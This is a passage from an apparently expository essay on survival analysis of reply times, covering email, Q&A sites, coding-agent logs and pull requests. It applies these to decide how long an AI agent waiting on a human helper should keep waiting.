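The medians in both columns grow as the silence continues, and during the first day they are close enough that an agent would usually make the same decision with either. The means differ by a factor of two and a half even at the start, because they depend on waits longer than a day, about which neither percentile provides information. By the end of a week, the lognormal mean is almost five times the Weibull mean.

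More data from the tail would help an agent choose between the lognormal and the Weibull. Under the lognormal, 2.2% of requests are still pending after a week, compared with 1.0% under the Weibull. In a log of 100 requests, that is about two pending requests versus one, a difference that chance could easily produce. In a log of 1,000, it is about 22 versus 10, which would usually be enough to tell the two distributions apart.

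### Where the lognormal fit fails

The lognormal with a spread of 2.67 is clearly wrong about very fast replies. Its most likely reply time is e^(μ−σ²), or about two seconds, but Kooti and colleagues measured a most likely time of two minutes. It also puts 1.7% of replies within ten seconds, which is barely enough time to read the message, and the Weibull puts 9% in the same interval.

This error has little effect on later forecasts. The remaining wait at time t depends only on the survival function from t onward, so once an hour has passed, it no longer matters how the model distributed replies within that hour. The error matters mainly to an agent that checks for a reply every few seconds and draws conclusions from the first minute of silence.

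Errors in the tail are more serious. Replies in the email data took 1,157 minutes (19 hours) on average, compared with 28 hours in the fit. Part of the gap may come from rounding "more than 90%" down to 90%, since 91% would give a mean of 20 hours. But the standard deviation was about 14 days in the data and 41 days in the fit. The data covered only a period of months, which cuts off the longest waits, so the true tail could be lighter than the fitted one or too long for the study to record. The data also include only messages that received a reply, so the forecasts in the tables assume that a reply will come.

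A lognormal hazard rises once and then falls, but the real hazard for a message sent at five in the afternoon may fall when the helper goes home and rise again the next morning. Reed, in *A flexible parametric survival model which allows a bathtub shaped hazard rate*, notes that neither the lognormal nor the Weibull can produce a hazard that falls and then rises. Reed's model multiplies a lognormal time by a second random factor between 0 and 1, and for some settings its hazard falls, rises and then falls again. The model has only one more parameter than the lognormal, but Reed tested it on data such as appliance failures and bird lifetimes, whose hazards do not follow a working day.

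## Do measured human replies show a falling hazard?

The hazard in the running example falls because every lognormal hazard eventually does. An agent can use published percentiles to check whether real replies behave the same way, without choosing a curve. The total hazard between two times is ln(S₁/S₂), where S₁ and S₂ are the shares of requests still pending at the first and second times. Dividing that total by the hours between them gives the average hazard. If a later interval has a lower average, the hazard must have fallen at some point, although it may also have risen along the way.

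### Email within the first day

The largest set of reply times comes from Kooti and colleagues. They selected 1.3 million pairs of Yahoo Mail users in which each person had sent the other at least five replies. Together, these pairs exchanged 187 million emails over several months. The records did not link replies to the messages they answered, so the researchers matched emails by subject line. They measured the wait from the first message if someone wrote several times before getting a reply.

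The median of 47 minutes gives an average hazard of 0.88 per hour up to that point. Over the rest of the first day, the share of replies still pending falls from 50% to 10%, which gives an average hazard of 0.069 per hour, about a thirteenth as high. The 0.069 is slightly too low because a little more than 90% of replies came within a day, but even 95% would raise it to only 0.10.

The hazard rises at first because people need time to read and type. It is still rising at two minutes, the most common reply time, because the number of replies per minute has levelled off while the pool of pending emails is still shrinking. It starts to fall some time later. It probably rises again on many mornings, since emails that arrived at night waited considerably longer for a reply than those that arrived during working hours.

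The same figures put a lower limit on the expected remaining wait after a day of silence. The first day can contribute at most 744 minutes to the 1,157-minute mean, which would happen if every email were pending for the first 47 minutes and half were pending for the other 1,393. At least 413 minutes must therefore come from waiting after the first day. At most a tenth of emails were still pending by then, so those emails had an average of at least 69 hours left to wait, compared with 19 hours for a new email. If exactly a tenth were still pending, the average remaining wait was at most 6.9 days, less than the 9.6 days given by the lognormal fit.

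Another check is to compare the mean with the median. If the hazard never falls, the mean is at most 1.44 times the median, the ratio for an exponential distribution. In the Yahoo data, the mean is about 25 times the median.

### A power law or a lognormal?

Researchers have argued more about a much smaller set of emails, which came from a university mail server and covered 3,188 accounts over 83 days. In *Probing human response times*, Johansen used 309,129 of these messages and found that the share of replies arriving per hour was close to 0.14/(t + 0.25), where t is the wait in hours. The 0.25 allows for the time people take to check their mail and write an answer. The formula fitted the data well for waits of up to a week, apart from a bump at 10 to 16 hours, which Johansen attributed to messages sent at the end of one working day and answered the next.

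The number of replies per hour can fall even when the hazard is constant. Under an exponential distribution, it falls only because fewer requests are left to answer. To get the hazard from Johansen's formula, we have to divide by the share of requests still pending. The table does this for both sets of emails.

| Emails | Interval | Share pending, start to end | Average hazard (per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
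| Yahoo Mail | First 47 minutes | 100% to 50% | 0.88 |
| Yahoo Mail | 47 minutes to 1 day | 50% to 10% | 0.069 |
| University, Johansen's fit | First hour | 98% to 75% | 0.26 |
| University, Johansen's fit | 1 hour to 1 day | 75% to 34% | 0.035 |
| University, Johansen's fit | 1 day to 1 week | 34% to 6% | 0.012 |

The fitted hazard falls for about four days and then rises. The rise comes from the formula, so it isn't evidence about how people behave. A curve of the form 1/(t + c) has an infinite total unless it is cut off, and with Johansen's constants it accounts for every reply within 11 days. All remaining replies have to arrive before that cut-off, so the hazard rises as the time left shrinks.

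The physicist Albert-László Barabási had reported a similar pattern in *Nature* in 2005, using the same server records. He described reply times as a power law with an exponent of about 1, meaning that the number of replies per hour falls in proportion to 1/t. This tail is heavier than that of the Pareto distribution with a = 1, for which replies per hour fall in proportion to 1/t².

Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral disputed this in *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns*. They kept 724 users who had sent at least ten replies and measured how well each user's waits matched a power law, a single lognormal, and a mixture of two lognormals. They then updated each model's probability one user at a time. Even when the power law started at 95%, its probability fell to practically zero after 140 users against the single lognormal, and after 49 against the mixture. The mixture fit best.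 For the heaviest users, its larger group of replies typically centred on a wait of about an hour and its smaller group on about two days.

This is good evidence against the power law that Barabási proposed, but weaker evidence for the mixture. Stouffer and colleagues tested only an exponent of 1, and only on waits between 100 and 10,000 seconds, the range for which Barabási had claimed it. They also wrongly treated the p-value of a goodness-of-fit test as the probability of the data under each model, so their final probabilities look more certain than they should. The mixture has five adjustable numbers, and for some users they fitted it to as few as ten replies.

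A mixture of fast and slow replies could matter a great deal to an agent that has waited overnight. Suppose 80% of replies follow a lognormal with a median of one hour and a spread σ of 1, and the other 20% follow a lognormal with a median of two days and a σ of 0.5. The hazard is 0.022 per hour after eight hours of silence and 0.007 after 16, then rises to 0.033 by the end of the second day. The expected remaining wait can therefore shrink for a while in the middle of a long silence. If the slow replies had a larger σ, the rise in the hazard would be smaller or absent.

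The university records are a poor basis for settling any of this because they give only the sender, recipient, size and time of each email, and don't identify replies. If A writes to B, and B sends A an unrelated email three days later, the analysis counts a three-day reply. This error adds long waits that never happened, and may help explain why the median in Johansen's fit is about seven hours when the Yahoo median is 47 minutes. Some of the shortest waits are also errors. Two of the researchers timed themselves answering "yes" to emails they had not read and needed at least six seconds, but about 1% of the waits Barabási plotted were shorter than that.

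Barabási and co-workers later proposed measuring reply time from when the recipient next sends any email, which suggests they are at their desk. This might reveal more about how people choose what to answer, but an agent's wait starts when it sends its request.

### Questions that nobody answers

All the email figures leave out messages that never got a reply. Kooti and colleagues also chose pairs of people who regularly answer each other, so their figures come from a favourable case.

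Suppose an agent sends 100 emails, of which 80 get replies on the Yahoo timetable and 20 never get one. After 47 minutes, 60 are still pending, compared with 50 if all 100 were going to get replies on that timetable. After a day, 28 are pending instead of 10, and 20 of those 28 will never get an answer.

| | Replies only | All 100 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Average hazard, first 47 minutes | 0.88 per hour | 0.65 per hour |
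| Average hazard, 47 minutes to 1 day | 0.069 per hour | 0.033 per hour |
| Share still pending after a day | 10% | 28% |

Leaving out unanswered emails makes the hazard look too high throughout, and the error grows as the silence continues. The true hazard equals the hazard among emails that will eventually get a reply, multiplied by the share of pending emails that will get one. This share is 80% at the start, 67% after 47 minutes and 29% after a day. Reply-only data therefore understate both the wait and the fall in the hazard, which is twentyfold in this example rather than thirteenfold.

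Survival analysis can keep unanswered requests in the sample. *Assessing the Performance of Question-and-Answer Communities Using Survival Analysis* (Ortega, Convertino and colleagues, 2014) did this for eight sites in the Stack Exchange network, where volunteers answer questions on subjects such as programming and mathematics. The researchers drew 5,000 random questions from each site and removed those with impossible dates. Statisticians call a question censored if it was still unresolved when the records ended. A question that had been open for three days by then counted as pending for those three days and then left the sample, so the estimate didn't require a guess about what happened afterwards.

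| Site | Questions | Resolved by the end of the records | Median time to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4,744 | 84% | 40 minutes |
| Server Fault | 4,552 | 81% | 1.4 hours |
| WordPress | 4,187 | 86% | 1.8 hours |
| SharePoint | 4,335 | 72% | 7 hours |
| Ask Ubuntu | 3,983 | 69% | 15 hours |

These figures rule out a constant hazard. Ask Ubuntu resolved half of its questions within 15 hours. If that rate had stayed constant, only about one question in 2,300 would still be open after a week. But 31% of the sampled questions were unresolved when the records ended, and few of them could have been less than a week old, because the sample came from the site's whole history.

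These numbers overstate the fall in the chance of getting help, because Ortega and colleagues counted a question as resolved only when the asker accepted an answer, and some people get a good answer and never return to accept it. Mamykina and colleagues (2011) had earlier found that more than 92% of questions on Stack Overflow, the programming site, received an answer.

Mamykina and colleagues looked only at questions that eventually got answers, and found a median of 11 minutes to the first answer and 21 minutes to the accepted one. Ortega and colleagues included unresolved questions, and found a median of slightly more than 30 minutes to an accepted answer. Leaving out unanswered questions lowers the median, but this may not explain the whole gap because the two studies used data from different years.

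The hazard also varied with the question. On Stack Overflow, it was 26% lower for a question at the upper quartile of length than for one at the lower quartile. It was 46% higher for a question at the upper quartile of audience size for its topic labels than for one at the lower quartile.

### People answering coding agents

Coding agents are AI programs that write and run software for a developer, and they log when their users respond. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex between September 2025 and June 2026, and measured the gap between the last event in a session and the developer's next message. The median gap was 1.4 minutes and the mean was 46.7 minutes. 90% of gaps were within 20.6 minutes and 99% were within 13.9 hours.

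| Silence so far | Still waiting | Average hazard until the next percentile (per hour) | Expected remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30 | 47 minutes |
| 1.4 minutes | 50% | 5.0 | 1.5 hours |
| 20.6 minutes | 10% | 0.17 | 6.0 to 7.3 hours |

The hazard falls much further and much sooner here than in the email data. It averages 30 replies per hour for each pending gap up to the median, and about one reply every six hours between 20.6 minutes and 13.9 hours. The figures for the expected remaining wait come from the mean and the percentiles, as for the Yahoo emails, and require no assumption about the shape of the distribution. A developer who has been silent for 21 minutes has probably gone to do something else, and on average the agent will wait most of a working day for the next message.

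Many of these gaps follow a finished task rather than a question, so the agent is not blocked while the developer reads the result or decides what to do next. The measure also requires a next message, so it leaves out sessions that the developer never came back to. The median session contained only one request and therefore no gap. The logs come largely from research work, so the habits of these 43 developers may not be typical.

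Zhu and colleagues report less about questions and permission prompts. They say that calls to Claude Code's tool for asking the user a question can take minutes. For Codex, they measured the time around each action beyond the action's own running time, which includes any wait for approval. Across 253,391 actions, the median was 0.13 seconds, and 99% were within ten seconds. They suspect that waits for approval explain the slow cases. But software can approve many actions automatically, and the measure also includes ordinary computing delays, so it is not a distribution of human reply times.

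*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a larger collection of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The sessions contain 8,601 uses of the question tool, and Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of its turns. Its measure of session length excludes idle periods of more than two minutes. That is reasonable for measuring work, but it would remove nearly all of the waiting, since gaps longer than two minutes account for at least 95% of total waiting time in the TraceLab data.

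### Waiting for someone to accept a change

When a coding agent finishes a task, it often submits a pull request, a proposed change that someone must accept ("merge") or close. This is closer to a request for approval than most chat messages are. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened in popular public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Of those that a person or software merged, 57.7% were merged within six minutes. Merged requests that had received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours.

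Nachuma and Zibran (2026) studied the same 33,596 pull requests in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* and found that 71.5% were merged, 21.6% were closed without a merge and 6.9% were still open when data collection ended. Together, the two studies imply that about 41% of all requests were merged within six minutes. If merging had continued at that rate, fewer than one in 200 would have been left after an hour. But the median time to a decision was 13 hours for requests from GitHub Copilot and nine hours for those from another agent, Devin. The mean was more than 80 hours for both, over six times the median for Copilot and nearly nine times for Devin. Codex's median was under an hour and its mean was 19.4 hours, more than 19 times as long. All three ratios are far above 1.44, the ratio under a constant hazard, so the hazard must have fallen for each agent's requests.

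The six-minute merges are weak evidence of how fast people answer a request for help. The developer who started the agent may just accept its work, and 80% of the merged requests that nobody reviewed or commented on went through in that time. The 2.2-hour median is a better guide for an agent that needs someone to look at its work, though it doesn't measure only human replies, because Russo also counted reviews and comments from bots and from the request's author.

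Bots also merge or close some requests themselves, and the records don't show which. Some projects automatically close requests that have been idle for too long. This would produce a burst of decisions at a fixed age, and the hazard would appear to rise at that age even if no person had looked at the requests.

Russo's analysis of waiting times also leaves out requests that were still open. Russo tested how much this matters on pull requests written by people in the same projects, which had 11 more months of follow-up. Applying the earlier cut-off date to them turned 8.1% of the resolved requests back into open ones, which removed them from the analysis. A short study is most likely to miss the slowest replies, and here the earlier cut-off reduced the variation in waiting times within projects by about a quarter.

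The waits also differed widely from one project to another. After accounting for the size of the change, the agent that made it and other known features, Russo found that 39% of the remaining variation in waiting times, measured on a logarithmic scale, was between projects (an intraclass correlation of 0.39). Without one unusual project, the figure drops to 31%. In a comparison of 280 projects, the typical wait for an agent's request was about 2.8 times as long in a project one standard deviation slower than average, at least for waits of several hours. For a person's request, it was about 2.2 times as long. An average hazard for all projects can therefore be a poor forecast for any one of them.

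### When AI agents answer each other

A falling hazard also appears in replies between AI agents. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) analysed the first week of Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents can post. Of 223,316 comments, 9.42% had a direct reply within five minutes and 9.82% within an hour, after adjusting for comments posted too near the end of the records to be followed that long. Among comments that got a reply, the median wait was 4.55 seconds, and 98% of the replies came within five minutes.

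The average hazard on Moltbook falls more than two hundredfold, from about 1.2 per hour in the first five minutes to 0.005 per hour in the next 55. A comment with no reply after five minutes had only about a 0.4% chance of getting one in the rest of the hour. For the Yahoo emails, however, five minutes of silence is no reason to give up, because half of the replies took longer than 47 minutes.

Nobody on Moltbook had to answer, and most comments were not requests for help, so the low reply rate doesn't predict how often an AI agent would answer a direct question from another. Eziz also cautions that the platform could have produced the pattern, for instance by showing agents only the newest comments or by running them in batches. The archive has a gap of almost 42 hours with no comments, but the results were nearly the same when Eziz used only later data.

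## Why does the chance of a reply fall as silence lengthens?

The hazard falls in nearly every record of human replies, but the reasons can differ. Sometimes the request's prospects never change, and the agent only learns from the silence that they were poor from the start. Sometimes the prospects get worse while the agent waits. Ord calls a change in what the observer knows "evidential" and a change in the thing itself "causal". The distinction matters because an agent may be able to bring a message buried in an inbox back to the helper's attention, but a helper who has always been slow will stay slow.

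### Selection among helpers

Suppose an agent sends half of its requests to helpers who reply at a constant rate of two per hour and half to helpers who reply at 0.1 per hour, and it cannot tell them apart. The average reply rate across pending requests, or hazard, starts at 1.05 per hour. After an hour, only 14% of the fast helpers' requests are still pending, compared with 90% of the slow helpers' requests, and the average hazard is 0.35. After three hours it is 0.11. The average falls because almost all the remaining requests are with slow helpers, even though each helper's rate stays constant.

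*Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 1963, reprinted 2000) describes the same pattern in the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jet airplanes. When Proschan pooled the times between failures, the failure rate seemed to fall. The rate was constant within each airplane but differed between airplanes. Proschan explained the fall with a theorem that if no individual failure rate ever rises, the failure rate of the mixture never rises either.

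For constant hazards the proof is short. If a helper has hazard k, a request to that helper is still pending at time t with probability e^(−kt). Writing E for the average over all requests, the hazard of the pool is

h(t) = E[k e^(−kt)] / E[e^(−kt)]

Differentiating this gives

h′(t) = −(variance of k among requests still pending at t)

Variance is never negative, so the pooled hazard can only fall or stay level, and it falls fastest when the remaining helpers differ most. If individual hazards also change over time, h′(t) is their average change minus the same variance. The pooled hazard can therefore fall even while every helper becomes more likely to reply.

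In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) warn against assuming that a trend in a group reflects a change in its members. As a group, released convicts become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been free, but this need not be true of any individual. A mix of reformed and unreformed convicts, each type with a constant rate of reoffending, would produce the same decline. An agent makes this mistake if it concludes from a falling chance of a reply that its helper is losing interest.

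### How a mixture produces a power law

In a more realistic pool, helpers' hazards vary over a range. For convenience, we can assume they follow a gamma distribution, whose density at k is proportional to k^(a−1) e^(−bk). The average hazard is a/b, and a larger a means that helpers are more alike.

A helper with hazard k stays silent until t with probability e^(−kt). By Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the density by this probability and gets k^(a−1) e^(−(b+t)k), which is another gamma distribution with b + t in place of b. Dorsch (2026), in an essay also titled *The Lindy Effect*, calls this the "just add the age" trick. The average hazard among pending requests is therefore

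h(t) = a/(b + t)

This is the hazard of the Pareto distribution of the second kind, so the agent with the heavy-tailed belief (a = 3, b = 4 hours) could believe that every helper has a constant hazard. It would estimate the average hazard at 0.75 per hour for a new request and 0.375 after four hours of silence. If it knew its helper better, it would learn less from the silence. With a = 30 and b = 40 hours, the average also starts at 0.75 but falls only to 0.68 after the same four hours.

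Ord's version makes every hazard between 0 and some maximum K equally likely. Averaging e^(−kt) over that range gives

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

and therefore

h(t) = 1/t − K/(e^(Kt) − 1)

In this continuous-time version of Laplace's rule, the hazard starts at K/2 and soon approaches 1/t, as it does under the Pareto distribution with a = 1. If K is two replies per hour, the hazard is 1 per hour at the start, 0.69 after one hour and 0.33 after three.

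The power law lasts only if hazards can be arbitrarily close to zero. If even the slowest helper takes 20 hours on average, no hazard is below 0.05 per hour. The pooled hazard then approaches 0.05 + 1/t, and the expected remaining wait cannot exceed 20 hours. Ord shows that with any such minimum, the tail eventually becomes exponential and the Lindy effect fades.

The argument can also work when individual hazards change over time. Suppose each helper's hazard is k times t, perhaps because helpers feel more pressure to answer with every hour, and k is again uniform from zero upwards. Ord's formula then gives a power-law tail with exponent 2. The agent's expected remaining wait is about equal to the silence so far, even though every helper becomes steadily more likely to answer. The effect disappears if individual hazards rise exponentially or faster.

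Differences between people explain part of the fall in the email data. Kooti and colleagues found median reply times of 13 minutes for teenagers and 47 minutes for users over 50. They trained a model to sort replies into three classes of about equal size: within 15 minutes, between 15 and 164 minutes, and slower. The model was right 56% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and the replier's past median reply time was the most useful predictor.

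Much of the variation must therefore be among messages to the same person, just as Russo's pull requests varied within projects as well as between them. Some messages take more work to answer. The median reply time was 56 minutes for emails with attachments and 32 minutes for those without. Selection can also occur among one helper's messages, since the easy questions are answered first.

### Requests that nobody saw

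If nobody ever sees a request, its chance of a reply is zero from the start. Mandelbaum and Shimkin (2000), in *A model for rational abandonments from invisible queues*, included such cases in a model of callers waiting for a call centre to answer. Each caller joins the real queue with probability q and otherwise enters a "fault state", in which nobody will ever pick up and nothing on the line reveals this.

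Let F(t) be the chance that a request gets a reply by time t if the helper has seen it, and let f(t) be the rate at which F(t) grows. Over all requests, the share with a reply by t is qF(t), so the survival function is 1 − qF(t) and the hazard is

h(t) = q f(t)/(1 − qF(t))

If replies to seen requests arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance that the helper never saw this one is

(1 − q)/(1 − q + q e^(−λt))

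The table assumes that replies to seen requests take an hour on average and that 10% of requests are never seen.

| Silence so far | Chance it was never seen | Chance of any reply | Chance of a reply in the next hour | Median remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90% | 57% | 49 minutes |
| 1 hour | 23% | 77% | 49% | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 2 hours | 45% | 55% | 35% | 2 hours 25 minutes |
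| 3 hours | 69% | 31% | 20% | infinite |
| 5 hours | 94% | 6% | 4% | infinite |

Since some requests never get a reply, the expected wait is always infinite. The median also becomes infinite after about two hours and 12 minutes, when the chance of any reply drops below one half. The chance of any reply is therefore a better summary. If a reply comes, the average further wait is still one hour, however long the agent has already waited. The hazard falls only because doubt grows about whether the helper saw the request.

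When helpers are often slow, silence is much weaker evidence that a request was never seen. If reply times for seen requests follow the lognormal distribution in the running example, and 10% of requests are again never seen, the chance that this request was never seen is 31% after five hours of silence, rather than 94%, and still only about 53% after a day.

Mandelbaum and Shimkin also show that the hazard can rise before it falls. In an ordinary queue where some callers hang up, a caller who stays on the line faces a rising hazard. Adding even a small chance of a fault makes the hazard fall eventually, because a long enough wait suggests that the caller isn't in the queue at all. They note real cases of this in Palm's older study of telephone exchanges around Stockholm, where subscribers who misdialled often heard no ringing tone and could have waited for ever.

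### Newer messages bury the request

A request's position in an inbox gets worse with time, whereas selection and never-seen requests change only what the agent knows. For *Email Overload*, Whittaker and Sidner (1996) interviewed 20 office workers at the software company Lotus and examined 18 of their mailboxes. The workers received an average of 49 messages a day. They often postponed messages that needed effort, a careful answer or information from someone else, and left them in the inbox as reminders.

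A message serves as a reminder only while it is visible. Workers who filed or deleted messages every day kept an average of 43 in the inbox, which fitted on two screens. With 49 new messages a day, a request would move off those two screens in about 21 hours if nobody removed any messages. Workers who didn't file had around 3,000 messages in the inbox and admitted they sometimes overlooked important tasks. One told the interviewer that "after a couple of days you're not going five screens up anymore".

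Buried messages can resurface. Other workers cleaned up their inboxes every one to three months, partly to catch things they had forgotten, and sent some late replies as a result. A request to such a person could have almost no chance of a reply for weeks, then a much better chance during a cleanup. Loss of relevance is harder to reverse. One worker described sifting through older messages until the less pressing ones had aged enough to delete.

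Hodas and Lerman (2013), in *Attention and Visibility in an Information-Rich World*, tried to separate burial under newer posts from loss of relevance. They studied links shared on Twitter and on Digg, a site where users voted for news stories. Both sites put the newest posts at the top. Twitter users who passed on a link usually did so within minutes of its arrival. The number of responses peaked at about two minutes and then fell roughly in proportion to t^(−1.15), where t is the time since the link arrived.

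On Twitter, a link's age when it reached the top of a user's feed made little difference to its chance of being passed on, even for links up to about a week old. If links became less appealing with age, users should have been less willing to share the older ones. Hodas and Lerman concluded that people respond to recent posts mainly because they are the easiest to find. The evidence from Digg was less clear, since it covered only a story's first 24 hours.

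Their result doesn't rule out selection, because the people who constantly check their feeds are also the ones who respond earliest. Requests for help also differ from links because many have a deadline. There is no use answering a question about tomorrow's meeting once the meeting is over, even if the question is still at the top of the inbox.

A message could become less likely to get a reply as newer messages bury it. Suppose a helper replies to a new message at a rate of one per hour, and this rate halves each time ten newer messages arrive. If ten arrive every T hours, the total hazard, which is the reply rate integrated over all time, is T/ln 2. Because this total is finite, some messages never get a reply.

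| Newer messages per hour | Time for the hazard to halve | Share never answered | Median reply time among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 hours | 6% | 43 minutes |
| 20 | 30 minutes | 49% | 23 minutes |

More email leads to fewer replies, but faster ones. Kooti and colleagues found that Yahoo users replied to about 25% of the day's emails when they received few and to less than 5% when they received about 100, while their median reply time fell. The share of emails answered also fell when the researchers counted only emails from known contacts, so spam cannot explain all of the drop. Users also wrote shorter replies on busy days, which would have made their replies faster even if older emails had not been buried under newer ones.

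Helpers can also pass over a request because newer work is more urgent. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (Karsai and Jo, 2024) describes a model in which tasks arrive at random and a person always does the one with the highest priority. When tasks arrive about as fast as the person can finish them, the number of tasks that wait a time w is proportional to w^(−3/2), up to a cut-off beyond which longer waits quickly become rare.

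For a helper who can finish 40 tasks a day, the cut-off is about seven hours if 20 arrive each day and nine and a half days if 36 arrive. If 50 arrive each day, a share 1 − 1/ρ of tasks (where ρ is arrivals divided by capacity), or one in five, never gets done, and the cut-off for the others is only 1.8 days. Records of completed tasks would make this helper look faster than the one who receives 36.

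Here the chance of a reply falls for both kinds of reason. Silence suggests that the request had a low priority from the start, and more urgent work may also have arrived since then. When work arrives as fast as the helper can finish it (ρ = 1), the amount of work ahead of the request goes up and down like a random walk, and the helper turns to the request when that amount reaches zero. Following Taleb, Ord describes the same mechanism for the Lindy effect and finds that the median remaining duration is three times the duration so far.

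### The helper's working hours

When the agent sends a message at night, the hazard depends more on the time of day than on the age of the request. Suppose a helper replies only from nine to five every day, at a constant rate of 0.5 per hour. If the agent sends its request at 9 p.m., the expected wait is 14.3 hours. By 9 a.m., the expected remaining wait has fallen to 2.3 hours. After those 12 hours of silence, the median remaining wait is 83 minutes for this helper, compared with about 23 hours in the lognormal example.

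The time of day can also make the expected wait grow quickly. When the agent sends a request at 4 p.m., the expected wait is 11.9 hours. If no reply comes by 5 p.m., the expected remaining wait is 18.3 hours, because the helper has gone home.

Silence outside working hours is not evidence that the helper missed the request. Suppose 10% of requests to this helper are never seen, and compare an agent that counts only working hours with one that assumes the helper replies at the same rate around the clock:

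| Time | Silence so far | Working hours so far | Chance it was never seen, counting working hours | Chance it was never seen, counting all hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 p.m. | None | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 9 a.m. | 12 hours | 0 | 10% | 98% |
| Noon | 15 hours | 3 | 33% | 99.5% |
| 5 p.m. | 20 hours | 8 | 86% | over 99.9% |

At nine in the morning, the agent that counts all hours would give up just as the helper sat down to read the message.

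Daily and weekly routines, combined with bursts of work, can be enough to produce heavy tails. Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009), in *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, used the university server records that Johansen also analysed. In their model, a person starts email sessions at rates that depend only on the hour and the day of the week, and sends several messages in quick succession in each session. At the 5% significance level, they could reject the model for only one of 394 users, compared with 344 for a power law. But they modelled the gaps between the emails a person sends, not the time a sender waits for a reply. They also fitted each person's routine separately, which gives the model a lot of freedom to match the data.

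Working hours alone are a rough guide, because people have meetings and breaks. *Coordinate* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2013) describes a Microsoft prototype that forecasts when someone will return to their desk, based on how long they have been away, the hour, the weekday and their calendar. After training on 559 of one user's appointments, it predicted with 92% accuracy whether the user would attend each of the next 100. This prediction is useful because people skip many of the meetings in their calendars, and this user attended only 64%.

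### Observations that separate the causes

An agent with a long log can start by looking at each helper separately, as Proschan did with airplanes. If the hazard is constant for each helper but falls in the pooled log, selection among helpers explains the fall. If it also falls for a single helper, the agent can compare similar questions to check whether the hard ones are just taking longer. Plotting replies by time of day shows how much of the remaining pattern comes from the helper's routine.

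A read receipt shows that a request reached the helper, but not that the helper will reply. *Characterizing and Predicting Email Deferral Behavior* (2019) cites research showing that people return to some emails several times and to others never. In the earlier example, replies take an hour on average and 10% of requests get none. That 10% might consist of 6% that never reach the helper and 4% that are read and ignored. If helpers immediately open every request that reaches them, then after three hours of silence the chance that no reply will come is 69% without a receipt and 47% with one.

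An hour without a reply is stronger evidence that no reply is coming if the helper spent it answering email than if they spent it in a meeting. Since people tend to send emails in bursts, the best chance of a reply may come soon after the helper starts writing to others. If the helper finishes such a session without replying, the agent learns more than it would from a whole night of silence.

The helper's replies to other people are especially useful evidence of why a request is still unanswered. If the helper answers nobody, they are probably away, and the agent has little reason to think that its own request will go unanswered. If they have answered messages that arrived later, absence doesn't explain the silence, and the request is more likely to be buried, difficult, unimportant to the helper or never seen.

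An agent that has written to several people can also compare its requests. Mandelbaum and Shimkin point out that a caller cannot tell a fault on one line from a failure of the whole system. But if an agent writes to ten usually prompt helpers and none replies during working hours, the most likely explanation is that its messages are not being delivered.

It is hard for an agent to confirm that newer messages have buried its request in a private inbox, because it cannot see what else has arrived. In a shared queue, such as a project's list of open pull requests, it can count the newer items. If burial is the cause, the chance of a reply should fall faster in busy weeks than in quiet ones, and should depend more on the number of newer items than on the hours elapsed.

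## When does further waiting stop being worth its cost?

Even if an agent knows how likely a reply is in the next hour, it still has to decide whether that chance justifies waiting. The decision depends on the cost of each hour of waiting, c, and on how much more a reply is worth than the agent's best alternative if it stops waiting, r. The cost-benefit ratio is c/r, and its inverse, r/c, is the reply's worth in hours of waiting. If a reply would save an employee ten hours of work and each hour of waiting wastes one hour, the reply is worth ten hours of waiting and the cost-benefit ratio is 0.1 per hour.

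The agent can use the log of 100 requests to work out when to stop waiting. For each interval, it divides the total time its requests spent pending by the number of replies it received.

| Interval | Replies | Total hours spent pending | Hours per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 50 | 75 | 1.5 |
| 1 to 2 hours | 14 | 43 | 3.1 |
| 2 to 4 hours | 12 | 60 | 5 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 8 | 80 | 10 |
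| 8 to 16 hours | 6 | 104 | 17 |
| 16 to 32 hours | 5 | 120 | 24 |
| 32 to 96 hours | 5 | 160 | 32 |

The hours of waiting per reply rise with every row, so the agent should stop before the first interval in which they exceed what a reply is worth. If a reply is worth seven hours of waiting, the agent should stop at hour four. If it is worth 20 hours, the agent should stop at hour 16, and if it is worth more than 32 hours, the agent should wait until the reply comes.

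### The hazard threshold

With very short intervals, this count becomes a rule about the hazard, which Mandelbaum and Shimkin derived for callers on hold. Suppose the agent will wait until time T at most. Let f(t) be the share of all requests that get a reply per unit of time at t, so f(t) = h(t)S(t). If a reply comes at some time v before T, the agent gains r − cv. If none comes, it loses cT. Its expected gain is therefore

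U(T) = ∫₀ᵀ (r − cv) f(v) dv − cT S(T)

Differentiating with respect to T gives

U′(T) = (r − cT) f(T) − cS(T) + cT f(T)

The two terms containing cT f(T) cancel, leaving

U′(T) = r f(T) − cS(T) = r S(T) [h(T) − c/r]

A slightly longer limit raises the expected gain if the hazard is above c/r and lowers it if the hazard is below c/r. The best limit, if it is neither zero nor infinite, must therefore be at a point where the hazard falls below c/r. The point where the hazard rises above c/r is a bad time to leave, because the agent has already waited through the unpromising part and is about to reach the better part.

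If the hazard only rises, the agent should either leave at once or wait until the reply comes, because waiting becomes more worthwhile with every minute. It should wait if the reply is worth more than the average wait. The agent with the bell-shaped belief, who expects a two-hour wait, should therefore wait for any reply worth more than two hours of its time. The same two options apply if the hazard is constant, because the agent then learns nothing new from silence.

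If the hazard only falls, the agent should stop waiting when the hazard reaches c/r. The agent with the heavy-tailed belief puts the hazard at 3/(4 + t) per hour, so it should wait at most three times the reply's worth in hours, minus four. It should wait up to 26 hours for a reply worth ten hours, and not wait at all for one worth less than an hour and 20 minutes.

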